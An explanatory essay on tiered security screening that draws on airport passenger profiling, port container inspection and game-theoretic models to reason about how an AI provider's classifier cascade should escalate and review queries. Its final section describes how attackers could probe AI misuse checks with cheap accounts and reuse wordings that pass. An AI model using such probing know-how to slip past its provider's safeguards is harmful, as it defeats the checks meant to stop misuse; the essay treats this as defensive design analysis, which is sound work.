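Derman, Lieberman and Ross also proved that the thresholds depend only on the order of the workers' success rates, not on their values. This makes the result useful when an airport has several kinds of check. Suppose the four passengers share one place in a strict lane, one in a medium lane and two in a basic lane. The first passenger goes to the strict lane if their score is above 0.695, to the medium lane if it is between 0.5 and 0.695, and to the basic lane otherwise. A better scanner in the strict lane would catch more threats without changing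 these thresholds.

McLay, Lee and Jacobson (2010), in *Risk-Based Policies for Airport Security Checkpoint Screening*, adapted the theorem into a quick method for assigning passengers to any number of security classes as they arrive, and identified a condition under which the method is optimal. *A Sequential Stochastic Security System Design Problem for Aviation Security* adds the earlier decision of which devices to buy within budget and space limits.

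More classes do not necessarily help much. *Making Skies Safer* (2008), an overview from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes an analysis in which two classes were particularly effective. Similarly, Bouchard found that a third language model rarely improves a cascade.

Scores can also change during screening. *Optimal aviation security screening strategies with dynamic passenger risk updates* (2012) models a checkpoint with several stages, where the airport updates each passenger's score and reassigns the passenger after every stage. A passenger who sets off the metal detector can move ahead of one who started with a higher score. The paper derives an optimal policy and compares a simulation-based method with two others in a two-stage system.

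The evidence for these models comes from calculations and simulations, not from working checkpoints. In the 2009 paper's illustrative example, a large proportion of the high-risk passengers became selectees, which shows that the rule allocates its slots sensibly when the risk scores are accurate.

### Capacity that renews every second

An AI provider continually gets new slots for the second check. In the earlier example, that check can handle 60 of the 1,000 queries that arrive each second. In *Stochastic sequential assignment problem with arrivals*, Righter extended the theorem to workers who arrive over time and found that thresholds still give the best policy. Righter also showed that the total value rises when job values vary more. For a provider, this means a first check that separates queries more sharply makes each slot more valuable.

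The threshold converges as the number of arrivals grows. With one slot for every four passengers, the first threshold is 0.695 for four passengers and 0.708 for eight, and it approaches 0.75, the score that a quarter of passengers exceed. *Asymptotic Optimal Policies for the Stochastic Sequential Assignment Problem* (Albright and Derman, 1972) studies this limit in general. A provider can therefore start by setting the threshold at a fixed quantile, such as the score that 5.5% of queries exceed, which keeps the load on the second check at 0.92.

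The threshold should still move with the queue. If q queries are already at the second check when another joins them, the newcomer adds on average

(q + 1)/(μ2 − x) seconds

of waiting, counting both its own time and the delay it causes for later queries. Here μ2 is the second check's capacity per second and x the number of queries that normally reach it per second. At 5.5% escalation, one more query adds 0.2 seconds when the second check is idle and 10 seconds when 49 others are there. If checking a certain query is worth five seconds of users' time, the provider should escalate it only when fewer than 24 others are there. The formula assumes that later queries keep arriving at the normal rate, so it slightly overstates the cost if the provider also raises the threshold for them.

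In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) developed a rule of this kind for social media, where human reviewers are the expensive check. In spring 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. Their algorithm sends a post to review when the weighted loss that a review would avoid exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, it did substantially better than methods that ignore congestion. They also proved that its average shortfall grows at most in proportion to the square root of the longest time a post stays in view. Relying only on AI or only on human review can produce a shortfall that grows in direct proportion to that time.

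The highest-scoring items should get the expensive checks when everything else will be let through, as at an airport, where passengers not selected for further screening board the plane. A social platform can also delete posts without review, so the three-band rule applies and reviewers mostly see borderline posts. That rule can go wrong if it considers only a post's average harm. Suppose every post in group A does very slight harm, while 90% of those in group B do a little good and 10% do serious harm. Group A's average harm is closer to the borderline, but the platform can safely delete all of group A, and only group B needs human judgement. An AI provider is in the airport's position if its first check can only pass or escalate a query, and in the platform's position if that check can also refuse one.

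Lee and Jacobson, in *Simulation of Dynamic, Risk-Based Aviation Security Screening Policy Performance*, recalculated an airport's thresholds at every arrival, weighing detection against waiting time. They compared a layout that sent each passenger to either a fast lane that caught 75% of threats or a slow lane that caught 90% with one that gave everyone the fast check, then gave passengers selected for more screening the slow one. The second layout needed more time on average to reach a similar detection rate, but it could catch more threats among those passengers, up to 97.5% if the two checks err independently and either can raise the alarm. The extra time matters less to an AI provider whose first check is a probe.

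All these thresholds depend on the distribution of scores. A provider can estimate it from recent traffic, but a new product or a news event can change it overnight. *Generalized Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Khatibi and Jacobson, 2018) presents methods that start without knowing the distribution and use the first arrivals to set thresholds for the rest. These methods guarantee a minimum result, but a provider that knows its distribution can do better.

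### Screening the same people repeatedly

The airport model assumes each passenger appears once. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied the case where the same people pass through checkpoints repeatedly and screeners keep no record of whom they have cleared. The question came from the debate over racial profiling, but the mathematics applies to any prior estimate of risk.

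Suppose there is one offender among N people, and person i is the offender with probability p_i. Each check goes to one person drawn by lot, and q_i is the chance that the lot falls on person i. If person i is the offender, it takes 1/q_i checks on average to find them. The expected number of checks is therefore

m = Σ p_i/q_i, with Σ q_i = 1

Raising q_i slightly reduces m at a rate of p_i/q_i². At the best allocation this rate is the same for everyone, because otherwise the agency could move some checks from one person to another and reduce m. So q_i² must be proportional to p_i, which gives

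q_i = √p_i / Σ_j √p_j and m = (Σ_j √p_j)²

Someone with nine times the risk should be checked three times as often. Uniform sampling (q_i = 1/N) and sampling in proportion to risk (q_i = p_i) both give m = N, in the second case because every term of the sum is 1.

For example, suppose ten people in a group of 100 each have a 5% chance of being the offender, and the other 90 each have a 1 in 180 chance. The offender is then as likely to be among the ten as among the other 90. The table gives the average number of checks needed.

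| Rule | Offender is high-risk | Offender is low-risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to risk | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| Highest risk first, nobody twice | 5.5 | 55.5 | 30.5 |

Sampling in proportion to risk finds a high-risk offender quickly, but when the offender is someone else, it uses half its checks on the same ten innocent high-risk people. The square-root rule uses the same risk estimates but wastes fewer checks, and it beats random screening. The security expert Bruce Schneier titled a 2009 blog post on the result *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, which is true of sampling in proportion to risk but not of the square-root rule.

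Press also considered checks that may fail to recognise the offender. If a check on person i works with probability s_i, the best q_i is proportional to √(p_i/s_i). Among people with the same p_i, those on whom the check works only a quarter as well should face twice as many checks. *Scaling Neural Program Synthesis with Distribution-based Search* (2021) proves the basic square-root result for an unrelated task, drawing computer programs at random until one works.

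The last row of the table shows how much worse a strategy does without memory. Vieira points out in *Sqrt-biased sampling* that strategies with memory can beat the square-root rule. An AI provider can easily record which accounts it has reviewed, so it should usually work down a list instead of choosing accounts at random. It would still need to recheck accounts it has cleared, because a harmless account can become dangerous or change hands.

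### One chance or many

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press's rule has the wrong objective for airports. A terrorist with a bomb has to be stopped before boarding, so the airport should minimize the chance that the attacker escapes on that one trip, rather than the average number of trips until detection. It can do this by checking the people with the highest scores. Meng also showed that when the airport can check many people at once, Press's formula can give some of them a probability of being checked above 1. The corrected rule checks those people every time and allocates the remaining checks in proportion to the square root of risk.

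Meng's example has 880 people, one of them a terrorist, and enough capacity to check 220 on each occasion. Forty people have a risk of 1 in 100 each, 200 have a risk of 1 in 400, and 640 have a risk of 1 in 6,400. If q_i is now the chance of checking person i on each occasion, the probability that the terrorist escapes L times in a row is

P_L = Σ p_i·(1 − q_i)^L

Meng derived the rule that minimizes this for any L. The table compares this rule with the simpler ones, using Meng's formulas for more than one chance.

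| Chances to catch the terrorist | Same top 220 every time | Square root | Uniform | Best rule for that number of chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 34% | 75% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 20% | 56% | 10% |
| 5 | 15% | 6.7% | 24% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 15% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Checking the same 220 highest-risk people is best when there is only one chance to catch a terrorist. More chances don't help this rule, because everyone else always gets through. As the number of chances grows, the best rule approaches uniform sampling. The square-root rule has the lowest average time to detection, but by 20 chances it lets more terrorists escape than uniform sampling does, because it checks each low-risk person only half as often.

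For an AI provider, the top-score rule suits harm that a single answer can cause, such as working attack code. A mixed rule suits periodic account reviews, where risk changes slowly and an offender may stay active for months. Some of those reviews should go to accounts with low scores. A long weapons project falls between these cases. The attacker passes the first check many times, but each query gets a new score, so the top-score rule can still catch a revealing query.

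### Where the scores can fail

All these rules assume that scores are calibrated, so that among people with a score of 1%, one in 100 is dangerous. With heavy traffic, however, the quantile rule requires only that the scores rank people correctly, while the square-root rule depends on the actual probabilities. The square-root rule is still less sensitive to bad scores than sampling in proportion to risk. If the ten "high-risk" people in Press's problem were no more dangerous than the other 90, the square-root rule would take 112 checks on average, compared with 164 for sampling in proportion to risk and 100 for uniform sampling. If the scores in Meng's one-chance example were worthless, 75% of terrorists would escape under the top-score rule, the same as with random selection.

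INFORMS describes a cost-benefit analysis in which the accuracy of the scores mattered more than the quality of the scanners when selectees, the passengers chosen for extra screening, were a small share of all passengers. As in any cascade, the expensive check can catch only what reaches it. If 30% of attackers become selectees, improving the selectee check from 90% to 99% catches another 2.7% of attackers, while raising the share of attackers who become selectees to 60% catches another 27%, even with the 90% check. Attacks are so rare, however, that an airport can hardly test how accurate its passenger scores are.

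The choice of items also affects how well a provider can calibrate its scores later. Reviewers label only the items they see, so a provider that sends them only the top-scoring items learns nothing about mistakes below the threshold. Lykouris and Weng showed that even a rule that favors sending uncertain types of post to review can gather too few labels, because it considers only the benefit of reviewing the post in question. Their algorithm therefore also sends some posts to review specifically to learn from their labels. It puts these posts first in the queue but allows only one of them there at a time, which limits the review capacity used for learning.

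The models also assume that the people being screened do not adapt to the rule, but a terrorist could take trial flights to learn how to avoid selection.

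## What studies of port screening found

Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, looked for the best way to search US-bound containers for a nuclear weapon. Unlike the passengers in the airport models, the smugglers in their model know the search plan and choose the container, shipper and shielding that suit them best. Later studies used records from working terminals and also used x-ray images to help choose which containers to check closely.

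### Eleven layers of security

In the model, a container passes through eleven layers. The first is certification under the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), a voluntary programme for companies that meet security standards. In 2006 it ran on an honor system, because customs lacked the resources to verify what companies reported. The second layer is the mechanical seal on the container's door, which a thief could defeat in minutes with primitive tools.

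The third is the Automated Targeting System (ATS), customs software that rates each container using its cargo list, its customs entry and the shipper's status. It flagged 2–3% of containers. In the model, these are untrusted and the rest are trusted. The cargo lists were unreliable because shippers could revise them for up to 60 days after the container arrived.

The remaining eight layers are four physical tests, each of which a container can face at both the foreign port and the American one. Passive scanners measure the radiation a container gives off, while radiography sends gamma rays through it to reveal dense objects.

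| Layer | Check | Time | Assumption in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shipper certification | None at the port | Stops 20% of attempts to use a certified shipper |
| 2 | Door seal | None at the port | Reveals 5% of attempts |
| 3 | Targeting score | None at the port | Flags 5% of weapons from uncertified shippers, none from certified ones |
| 4 and 8 | Passive neutron scan | 5.5 seconds, shared with the gamma scan | Fails behind thick shielding |
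| 5 and 9 | Passive gamma scan | 5.5 seconds, shared with the neutron scan | Rarely notices a weapon |
| 6 and 10 | Radiography | 3 minutes | Cannot see through the densest 10% of containers |
| 7 and 11 | Manual opening | 1 hour for a team of five | Finds the weapon |

The physical tests form a cascade like those for AI queries. The team assumed that radiography would raise false alarms on 5% of harmless containers by showing something the operator could not explain. If inspectors also open the 10% that are too dense to see through, they manually inspect 15% of the containers that go through radiography.

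### Planning against an opponent who moves second

Wein and colleagues compared two kinds of policy. Under the first, which was close to American practice at the time, only untrusted containers get any physical test. Under the second, every container gets the passive scans. Radiography then covers all untrusted containers, the trusted ones that fail a passive scan, and a share *a* of the trusted ones that pass.

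Let g stand for the government's choices: the share *a*, the alarm thresholds, and the numbers of machines and inspection teams. Let h stand for the smugglers' choices: the thickness r of the shielding, a 20-foot or 40-foot container, and a certified or uncertified shipper. If DP is the probability of detecting the weapon and K the yearly cost, the government's problem is

maximize over g the minimum over h of DP(g, h)

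subject to

K(g) ≤ B

P(T_E > 6 hours) ≤ 0.01

P(T_D > 4 hours) ≤ 0.05

r ≤ 84.8 cm

The government therefore judges each plan by the lowest detection probability smugglers could achieve against it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it.

B is the budget, and T_E and T_D are the times a container spends in testing at the foreign and the American port. Testing must take no more than six hours for 99% of containers at the foreign port and no more than four hours for 95% at the American port. These limits match the time containers already spend waiting. Containers reach the foreign port about six hours before their loading slot, and a container held longer may miss the ship. After unloading, they typically sit in the American port for four hours.

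The team limited the shielding's weight to about 13,000 pounds, a fifth of what a container may carry, because they assumed that more would look suspicious. A layer of lithium hydride 84.8 cm thick weighs about that much.

No formula solves this problem, so the team used a computer to search for good plans. The smugglers' best response was to use as much shielding as allowed, which made the passive scans useless, and to hide the weapon among steel goods in a 20-foot container, which radiography could not penetrate. They also did best with an uncertified shipper, because certification was the most likely of the early layers to stop them.

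### The ceiling on testing only flagged containers

When inspectors test only flagged containers, the first three layers limit detection however good the physical tests are. A weapon from a certified shipper has to get past certification and the seal. The score never flags it, so it faces no further test. Its chance of detection is

1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 0.24

A weapon from an uncertified shipper has to get past the seal, and then the score flags it with probability 0.05. If the later tests catch every flagged weapon, the chance of detection is

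1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975

Wein and colleagues report 24% and 9.75% as the highest detection rates achievable at any cost. Both limits arise because the second check cannot catch what the first one passes, as in a cascade of AI checks. Smugglers who know the policy will choose an uncertified shipper, so the government can count on only 9.75%.

The team admits choosing the three early probabilities "somewhat arbitrarily", though it tried to err on the high side, so the exact ceiling is a guess. If the ATS flagged 20% of weapons from uncertified shippers instead of 5%, the ceiling for those shippers would rise to 24%, the same as for certified ones. Under the model's other assumptions, even perfect scoring of uncertified shippers could not raise guaranteed detection above 24%, because smugglers would switch to certified shippers.

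Testing some trusted containers removes the ceiling. Wein and colleagues thought a detection probability of 20–40% might be enough to deter an attack, and they advised inspecting 20–40% of trusted containers at random, in addition to those the ATS flags. If inspectors test a random share *a* of trusted containers and always find the weapon when they do, the chance of catching one from an uncertified shipper becomes

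1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − a)

This gives 28% for a = 0.2 and 46% for a = 0.4. Smugglers cannot avoid the draw by appearing low-risk, because the draw does not depend on the score.

### What near-certain detection would cost

Full detection requires radiographing every container and manually inspecting each one that radiography cannot clear. The team estimated that this would cost $1.8 billion a year for testing at American ports and $11.0 billion a year for testing abroad.

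Based on the model's inputs, most of the domestic cost comes from opening containers by hand, and nearly all of those containers are harmless. Cranes unload 90 containers an hour from a ship, and 15% of them, or 13.5 an hour, need opening. Each takes a team an hour, so a ship needs at least 14 teams. One team per ship costs $80 million a year across all American ports, so 14 cost about $1.1 billion. Five radiography machines add $235 million, moving containers to and from them adds about $440 million, and the passive scans add $16 million, for a total of about $1.8 billion.

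With a = 0.3, the same arithmetic gives about $650 million a year and a detection probability of 37%. That may be better value if 37% is enough to deter smugglers, but nobody has measured how high the probability must be to deter them.

Testing abroad costs more because the study's model has three times as many foreign terminals as American ones, and the foreign terminals run three shifts a day instead of two. The team still favoured it because by the time a bomb is found in an American port, it may be too late. Testing abroad is comparable to checking an AI model's answer before releasing it.

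Reducing manual work lowers costs the most. High-energy x-rays can penetrate 41 cm of steel, compared with 16 cm for the gamma machines. Using them on dense containers cut the total cost roughly in half, while sending images elsewhere so that several operators could read them at once saved only 2–3%.

A hypothetical $100 electronic seal that revealed 95% of break-ins would achieve over 95% detection for about $200 million a year without any port tests. Putting it only on untrusted or dense containers would cut the cost to about $25 million, but a weapon in an ordinary 40-foot container from a certified shipper would still have only a 24% chance of being detected.

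Wein and colleagues urge caution about these costs, which leave out installation, training and space. They also used expert judgement to estimate the share of false alarms that radiography could resolve, because they knew of no data. Their assumption that operators recognise any weapon the machine can show is probably too optimistic. When ABC News shipped 15 pounds of depleted uranium in a lead-lined steel pipe, the operator missed it, although the object was clearly visible when the same image was examined later.

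### A simulation of two real terminals

The 2006 model assumes that containers arrive steadily, but real arrivals come in waves. Bakshi, Flynn and Gans (2011), in *Estimating the Operational Impact of Container Inspections at International Ports*, used a month of records of more than 900,000 container movements at two of the world's largest terminals. Arrivals could differ fivefold from one hour to the next. The team added simulated inspections to the real arrival and departure times and counted how many containers would have missed their ships.

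The study first simulated targeted screening under the Container Security Initiative, an American programme at foreign ports. Customs flags some US-bound containers a day before departure, and terminal staff pull them from the stacks for a scan with handheld radiation detectors and a high-energy x-ray machine. An inspection takes 20 minutes on average, so one station can handle about three containers an hour.

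At Terminal A, one station could inspect 4% of US-bound containers with hardly any delays. At 5%, about 16% of the inspected containers missed their ships, by nearly seven hours on average. At 7%, more than 99% were late. Terminal B had more US-bound traffic and reached its practical limit at 1.5%. A second station doubled these limits. Queueing theory predicts such a steep rise in delay, but these figures reflect the timing of real traffic.

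The alternative gives every container a quick check, whatever its destination. Trucks drive through a radiation detector and a medium-energy x-ray machine in 25 seconds. The team assumed that the two machines raise alarms independently, at rates of 5% and 1%, so 5.95% of containers go on to a second drive-through check that takes 90 seconds on average. A high-energy x-ray machine is available for the few that remain unclear.

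| | Targeted regime | Quick scan of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic covered | 5% of US-bound containers at Terminal A, 1.5% at Terminal B | All containers |
| Time for the first physical check | 20 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Time for the follow-up check | None simulated | 90 seconds |
| Cost per inspected container | $109 at A, $131 at B | About $3 at both, including follow-up |

With nine quick-scan stations and one follow-up station at Terminal A, the queue averaged less than one truck at the gate and about two at the follow-up check. No US-bound container missed its ship, but about 2,500 other containers with very short stays did. Shippers could presumably deliver these earlier.

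The gate queue was occasionally much longer than average. It stayed at or below 15 trucks 99% of the time but peaked at 145, enough to block city streets. With three gate stations instead of four, the 99th-percentile queue rose to 161 trucks. Bakshi and colleagues suggest giving trucks appointments to reduce the peaks.

Averaged over all US-bound containers, the targeted regime costs only $5.44 per container at Terminal A and $1.97 at Terminal B, where it costs less than the quick scan. The average is low because the regime leaves nearly all containers unscanned. If it were expanded to full coverage, the cost per scanned container would stay near $100, and terminals would have to pull far more containers from their stacks. The simulation leaves out that disruption, so it probably makes the targeted regime look better than it is.

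### How far to trust the quick scan

The arrival and departure times were real, but the inspection times and alarm rates came from experts. Charles Massey, a security consultant who had managed a border and maritime security programme at Sandia National Laboratories, supplied most of them, and terminal managers estimated the times for cranes and trucks.

The most important guess is the 25-second scan time, which assumes that software reads the images. In American pilot projects, officers read them by eye and a scan took three to five minutes. If each truck had to wait that long, the terminal would need roughly 65 to 108 quick-scan stations instead of nine.

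A pilot in Hong Kong also had too few people to study all its images. *The Optimal Spatiotemporal Deployment of Radiation Portal Monitors Can Improve Nuclear Detection* (Wein, Liu and colleagues, 2007) reports that the pilot scanned every truck entering two terminals without disrupting traffic. But a person needed about two minutes to study each image, so operators looked only at images of containers that had set off a neutron alarm, and well-shielded material would not set one off.

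The alarm rate matters almost as much as the reading time. The follow-up station can handle 40 containers an hour. If 600 arrive at the terminal each hour, the 5.95% alarm rate used by Bakshi and colleagues would take up 89% of the station's capacity, and a rate of 6.7% would fill it. In the 2006 model, radiography leaves 15% of containers unresolved, which would mean 90 an hour. Medium-energy x-rays penetrate deeper than the gamma rays in that model, so a lower rate is plausible, and Bakshi and colleagues consider theirs conservative. A second follow-up station would also cost only about $4.6 million in equipment, so the plan can tolerate an error in the alarm rate more easily than one in the assumptions about automatic reading.

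The simulation cannot show how many weapons either regime would catch, because the government keeps the scanners' miss rates secret. Bakshi and colleagues argue that the quick scan should miss no more than the targeted regime does, since it uses better radiation detectors and can still be followed by a scan in the high-energy machine. But that machine scans only containers that the quicker checks fail to clear, so a weapon that passed the first scan would never reach it. The simulation does support the claim that a port could give every container some physical check without stopping trade, provided the software works.

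The Hong Kong study also found a way to test trucks for longer without adding delay. Trucks already stop at the gate for about a minute while staff check the driver's identity. Six radiation detectors in each lane could test the truck during that minute and reliably detect neutron sources about a third as strong as the weakest detectable before. This would offset some shielding around plutonium but would still not reveal a uranium weapon.

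### Choosing the check by what is in the container

A targeting score estimates how suspicious a container is, but it doesn't indicate which test would work on it. Gaukler, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting nuclear materials smuggling*, proposed x-raying every container first and using the image to choose the next test. They focused on highly enriched uranium, which gives off little radiation and is easy to shield.

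A computer uses the image to estimate the materials inside and calculate the container's "hardness", or how difficult it would be for a passive detector to tell whether uranium is present. Clothing and plastic hide little radiation, so a container full of them is easy. A load of iron is hard because it blocks radiation, and fertilizer is hard because it emits its own. Easy containers go to the passive detector, while hard ones go straight to an active detector, which fires neutrons into the container and measures the response. Any container that fails the active test gets a manual search.

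Like the second probe that Pona and colleagues trained, the method reserves the more resource-intensive check for cases where the less intensive one is likely to fail.

To compare this with score-based targeting, Gaukler and colleagues needed a measure of how good the score is. They used the trust ratio δ, the probability that a high-risk container holds uranium divided by the same probability for a low-risk one. If the score labels a share H of all containers high-risk, the share of uranium shipments among them is

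δH / (1 − H + δH)

With H at 5% and a ratio of 1, the score catches 5% of uranium shipments, no better than a random draw. That share rises to 34% at a ratio of 10 and 72% at a ratio of 50. The team considered 10 realistic, following an earlier study of airport baggage.

This estimate is much more optimistic than the 2006 model, in which the score flagged 3% of harmless containers and 5% of weapons from uncertified shippers, a trust ratio of only about 1.7. With a ratio of 10 and 3% flagged, the score would catch about 24% of those weapons, and the ceiling on detection for uncertified shippers would rise from 9.75% to about 27%. Smugglers would then switch to certified shippers, where the ceiling is 24%. Both ratios are guesses about the same software by different groups of specialists, and using the more optimistic one more than doubles the detection that the government can count on.

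In a test with four invented types of cargo, routing by hardness almost always gave better combinations of detection and delay than routing by the score at ratios of 1 and 10. The score did better only at a ratio of 50 and for plans that accepted long delays in exchange for high detection. Adding an x-ray for every container often shortened the average time in the system, because fewer containers went through unnecessary slow tests.

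The team based parts of this example, including the active detector's performance, on "educated assumptions", and a real port would handle far more than four types of cargo. Gaukler and colleagues keep the score in their hybrid system, which sends high-risk containers directly to a manual search and the rest through the x-ray. Detection is higher than with either method alone, though the average wait may be longer than with the x-ray method.

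In *Using Container Inspection History to Improve Interdiction Logistics for Illicit Nuclear Materials*, Li, Gaukler and Ding (2013) modeled passing the foreign port's measurements on to the American port. When each port applies its own threshold, a container that reads just below both limits gets through, while one that reads slightly above one limit and very low on the other gets searched. Judging the two readings together corrects this, and it significantly raised detection in their model. Anthropic's probe cascade similarly benefits from combining the scores of its two checks.

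### The American scanning mandate

Congress ordered full scanning before most of this research appeared. Under a 2007 law, no container may enter the United States by sea unless it was scanned at a foreign port before loading, with both imaging and radiation detection equipment. The deadline was July 2012. *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, the relevant section of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security postpone it by two years at a time if at least two of six conditions hold. These include too many false alarms, serious harm to trade and the lack of an automatic alert for suspicious cargo. The quick-scan plan depends on the same alert technology.

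Customs made little progress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that scanning at larger ports had never stayed above 5%, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *GAO* (2009). FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* reported that Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano postponed the deadline shortly before it arrived, citing harm to trade and a lack of space at foreign ports. The Loadstar's *US port capacity* describes a second delay, of two years. In a letter about that delay, the Secretary called the law an "unfunded mandate" and doubted that the department could fully comply even in the long term.

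The requirement was still law in June 2025, with the 2012 date unchanged and no limit on the number of extensions. The same section of the U.S. Code also requires a tiered system in which customs screens every container for risk and scans or searches all high-risk ones before they leave an American port. "Screening" here can be just a document review, so a container can pass it without a physical test. In a report that includes information from June 2024, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had not fully assessed how well its approach to securing ships and cargo works.

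Land borders have a separate target under a 2021 law that required customs to plan for scanning all incoming vehicles and rail freight by 2027, according to GAO. Between 2020 and 2024, the share scanned rose from 2% to 8% for passenger vehicles and from 16% to 27% for commercial ones, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026).

Shipper certification has become stricter since 2006. Officers now validate a company only after visiting its premises to confirm its paperwork. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record From January 2027* (2026) reports that from January 5, 2027, foreign companies that import goods in their own name will need this validation or a validated customs broker.

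Site visits should make it harder to set up a sham company, but a smuggler may still be able to get a job with a real one. GAO estimated that drug cases made up just under half of the security incidents involving certified companies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Customs does not collect complete data on these incidents, so there is little evidence on what share of smuggling attempts certification stops.

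## How adversaries exploit tiers, and what defenders can do

The smugglers in the port models know the inspection plan from the start. Airports and AI providers keep their plans secret, but attackers can learn a lot about them by going through the checks and seeing what happens.

### The Carnival Booth argument

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) showed how a terrorist group could do this to the program that picked passengers for extra screening on American flights. On each flight, the program chose the passengers who best matched its secret profile, plus a few at random.

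The group first sends a member on a trip unarmed and with no plan to do harm. If security staff select that person for a closer check, the group tries someone else. Once a member has made several trips without being selected, the group sends them on the real mission. Keeping the profile secret does not prevent this, because selectees notice when staff search their bags or send them to a separate line. The name refers to the fairground worker who invites passers-by to step up and see if they win.

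A short formula gives the size of the advantage. Let b be the chance that the basic check catches an armed attacker, s the chance that the stricter check does, and h the chance that the attacker gets the stricter check. The chance of catching the attacker is then

b + h(s − b)

Chakrabarti and Strauss arbitrarily set b at 25% and s at 75%, and assumed that the airport could give the stricter check to 8% of passengers. If the airport picks all 8% at random, h is 8% and it catches 29% of attackers. In their version of the profile system, the profile selects 6% of passengers and the airport picks another 2% at random. The chance of catching an attacker is then 26% plus half the chance that the profile flags the attacker.

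| How the airport selects | Attacker's chance of the stricter check | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 8% at random | 8% | 29% |
| Profile, which never flags this attacker | 2% | 26% |
| Profile, which flags this attacker 6% of the time | 8% | 29% |
| Profile, which flags this attacker 50% of the time | 52% | 51% |

The profile system does worse than random selection only against attackers it has less than a 6% chance of flagging. Because it flags 6% of all passengers, these attackers are people who look less suspicious than the average traveller. Trial trips can identify them.

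Real scores were confidential, so Chakrabarti and Strauss tested the method on several invented distributions, in which terrorists scored higher than other passengers on average. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of trial trips. When the group required four unflagged trips before an attack, the profile system did worse than random selection. When it required six, the profile gave no useful help. A more accurate profile made little difference to either number of trips.

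However, it would make a suitable member harder to find, which these results leave out. In one simulated profile, terrorists averaged 50 points out of 100 and other passengers 30. In a sharper one, the averages were 70 and 20. A rough calculation from these distributions suggests that more than half of recruits would pass four trips unflagged under the weaker profile, but only about one in nine under the sharper one, so a small group might run out of people before finding one who passes.

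The group's advantage over random selection is also only three percentage points, while the profile is 22 points more likely than random selection to catch an attacker whom it flags half the time. If the profile flags half the attackers who have made no trial trips, it catches more attackers overall than random selection does, unless more than 88% of attackers have learned to avoid it. Still, the most dangerous groups may be the most willing to prepare. Chakrabarti and Strauss cite press reports that the September 11 hijackers practised on the same flights they later attacked.

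An airport that expects trial trips can also adjust its system. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* (Cavusoglu and colleagues, 2013) modelled attackers who change their behaviour to fool the profile. With the best settings, profiling did at least as well as no profiling on total cost, detection and inspections of innocent passengers. But the settings matter. *An Analysis of the Impact of Passenger Profiling for Transportation Security* (Cavusoglu, Koh and Raghunathan, 2010) studied a system that hand-searches everyone the profile flags and sends everyone else through a screening device. If the device is good enough, adding the profile can raise costs and inconvenience while lowering detection. Using two devices, each tuned for one group, reduced the inconvenience to innocent passengers and left society better off overall, even when the devices were good.

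### Which assumptions hold for AI queries

The Carnival Booth argument assumes that trial trips have no downside for the attackers, that they can tell when they have been selected, and that the profile stays the same. It also assumes that the attackers are a large group, that the profile scores each member separately, and that the group will attack no matter what it learns.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, questioned the last two assumptions. In their example, a lone terrorist will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The basic check catches 20% of attackers, the stricter one catches 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of flagging this person. Without a trial trip, the chance of success is

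0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%

so the terrorist attacks. After a trial trip, a terrorist whom the profile has flagged expects only a 15% chance and gives up. One whom it has not flagged attacks with an 80% chance. The overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.80, or 32%, because the trial trip discourages some attacks that would have succeeded.

This result assumes a lone terrorist. If the group has two members and the profile scores them independently, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 64%, and the chance of success after trial trips rises to 51%. If the profile always gives both the same label because they are connected, the chance of success stays at 32%. The chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether screeners can tell that the people testing the system belong to the same group.

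This is difficult for an AI provider, whose system is more exposed than an airport in three ways. Accounts are cheap, and one person can hold many. Attackers can also see when a query is refused. Until the provider updates its classifier, a wording that passes once will usually pass again from another account.

However, testing most AI checks is riskier than testing an airport passenger profile. An unarmed trip reveals whether the profile selects a particular person, but not whether a scanner would find a bomb. Chakrabarti and Strauss point out that testing a scanner means carrying a weapon through it and risking arrest. Similarly, most AI checks score the content of a query, so testing them on harmful content means sending some. The provider can log the attempt, and the query is itself evidence of what the user wants. Even against Anthropic's older classifiers, paid attackers needed tens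 of thousands of queries per serious vulnerability, which would leave a long record.

The record protects the provider only if a person or an automated system examines it and can act on the result. An attacker may lose only an account over a failed query, whereas a failed test at an airport can lead to prison. Account-level restrictions are also closer to the original Carnival Booth problem, because if a provider visibly limits some accounts, their owners learn how it has rated them without sending anything harmful.

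### When screening deters attackers

Game theory can help estimate how much an adversary must lose from a failed attempt. *Balancing congestion and security in the presence of strategic applicants* (Wang and Zhuang, 2011) combines it with the single-server queue. The screener first sets a policy that everyone can observe, and honest and hostile applicants then decide whether to apply. The screener gains from each honest applicant it admits and loses from each hostile one. Honest applicants want to get in without a long wait, so strict screening can drive them away.

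Song and Zhuang (2015), in *Two-stage security screening strategies in the face of strategic applicants*, extended this to two checks that both make mistakes. The first labels applicants good or bad. The screener then chooses what share of each group to send to the second, which can reject them. Suppose a hostile applicant gains g by getting through and loses l if caught, and the chance of being caught is P. Applying is worthwhile if

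g(1 − P) > l·P

so screening deters the applicant when P reaches g/(g + l). If the gain and the loss are equal, the screener has to catch half of all hostile applicants.

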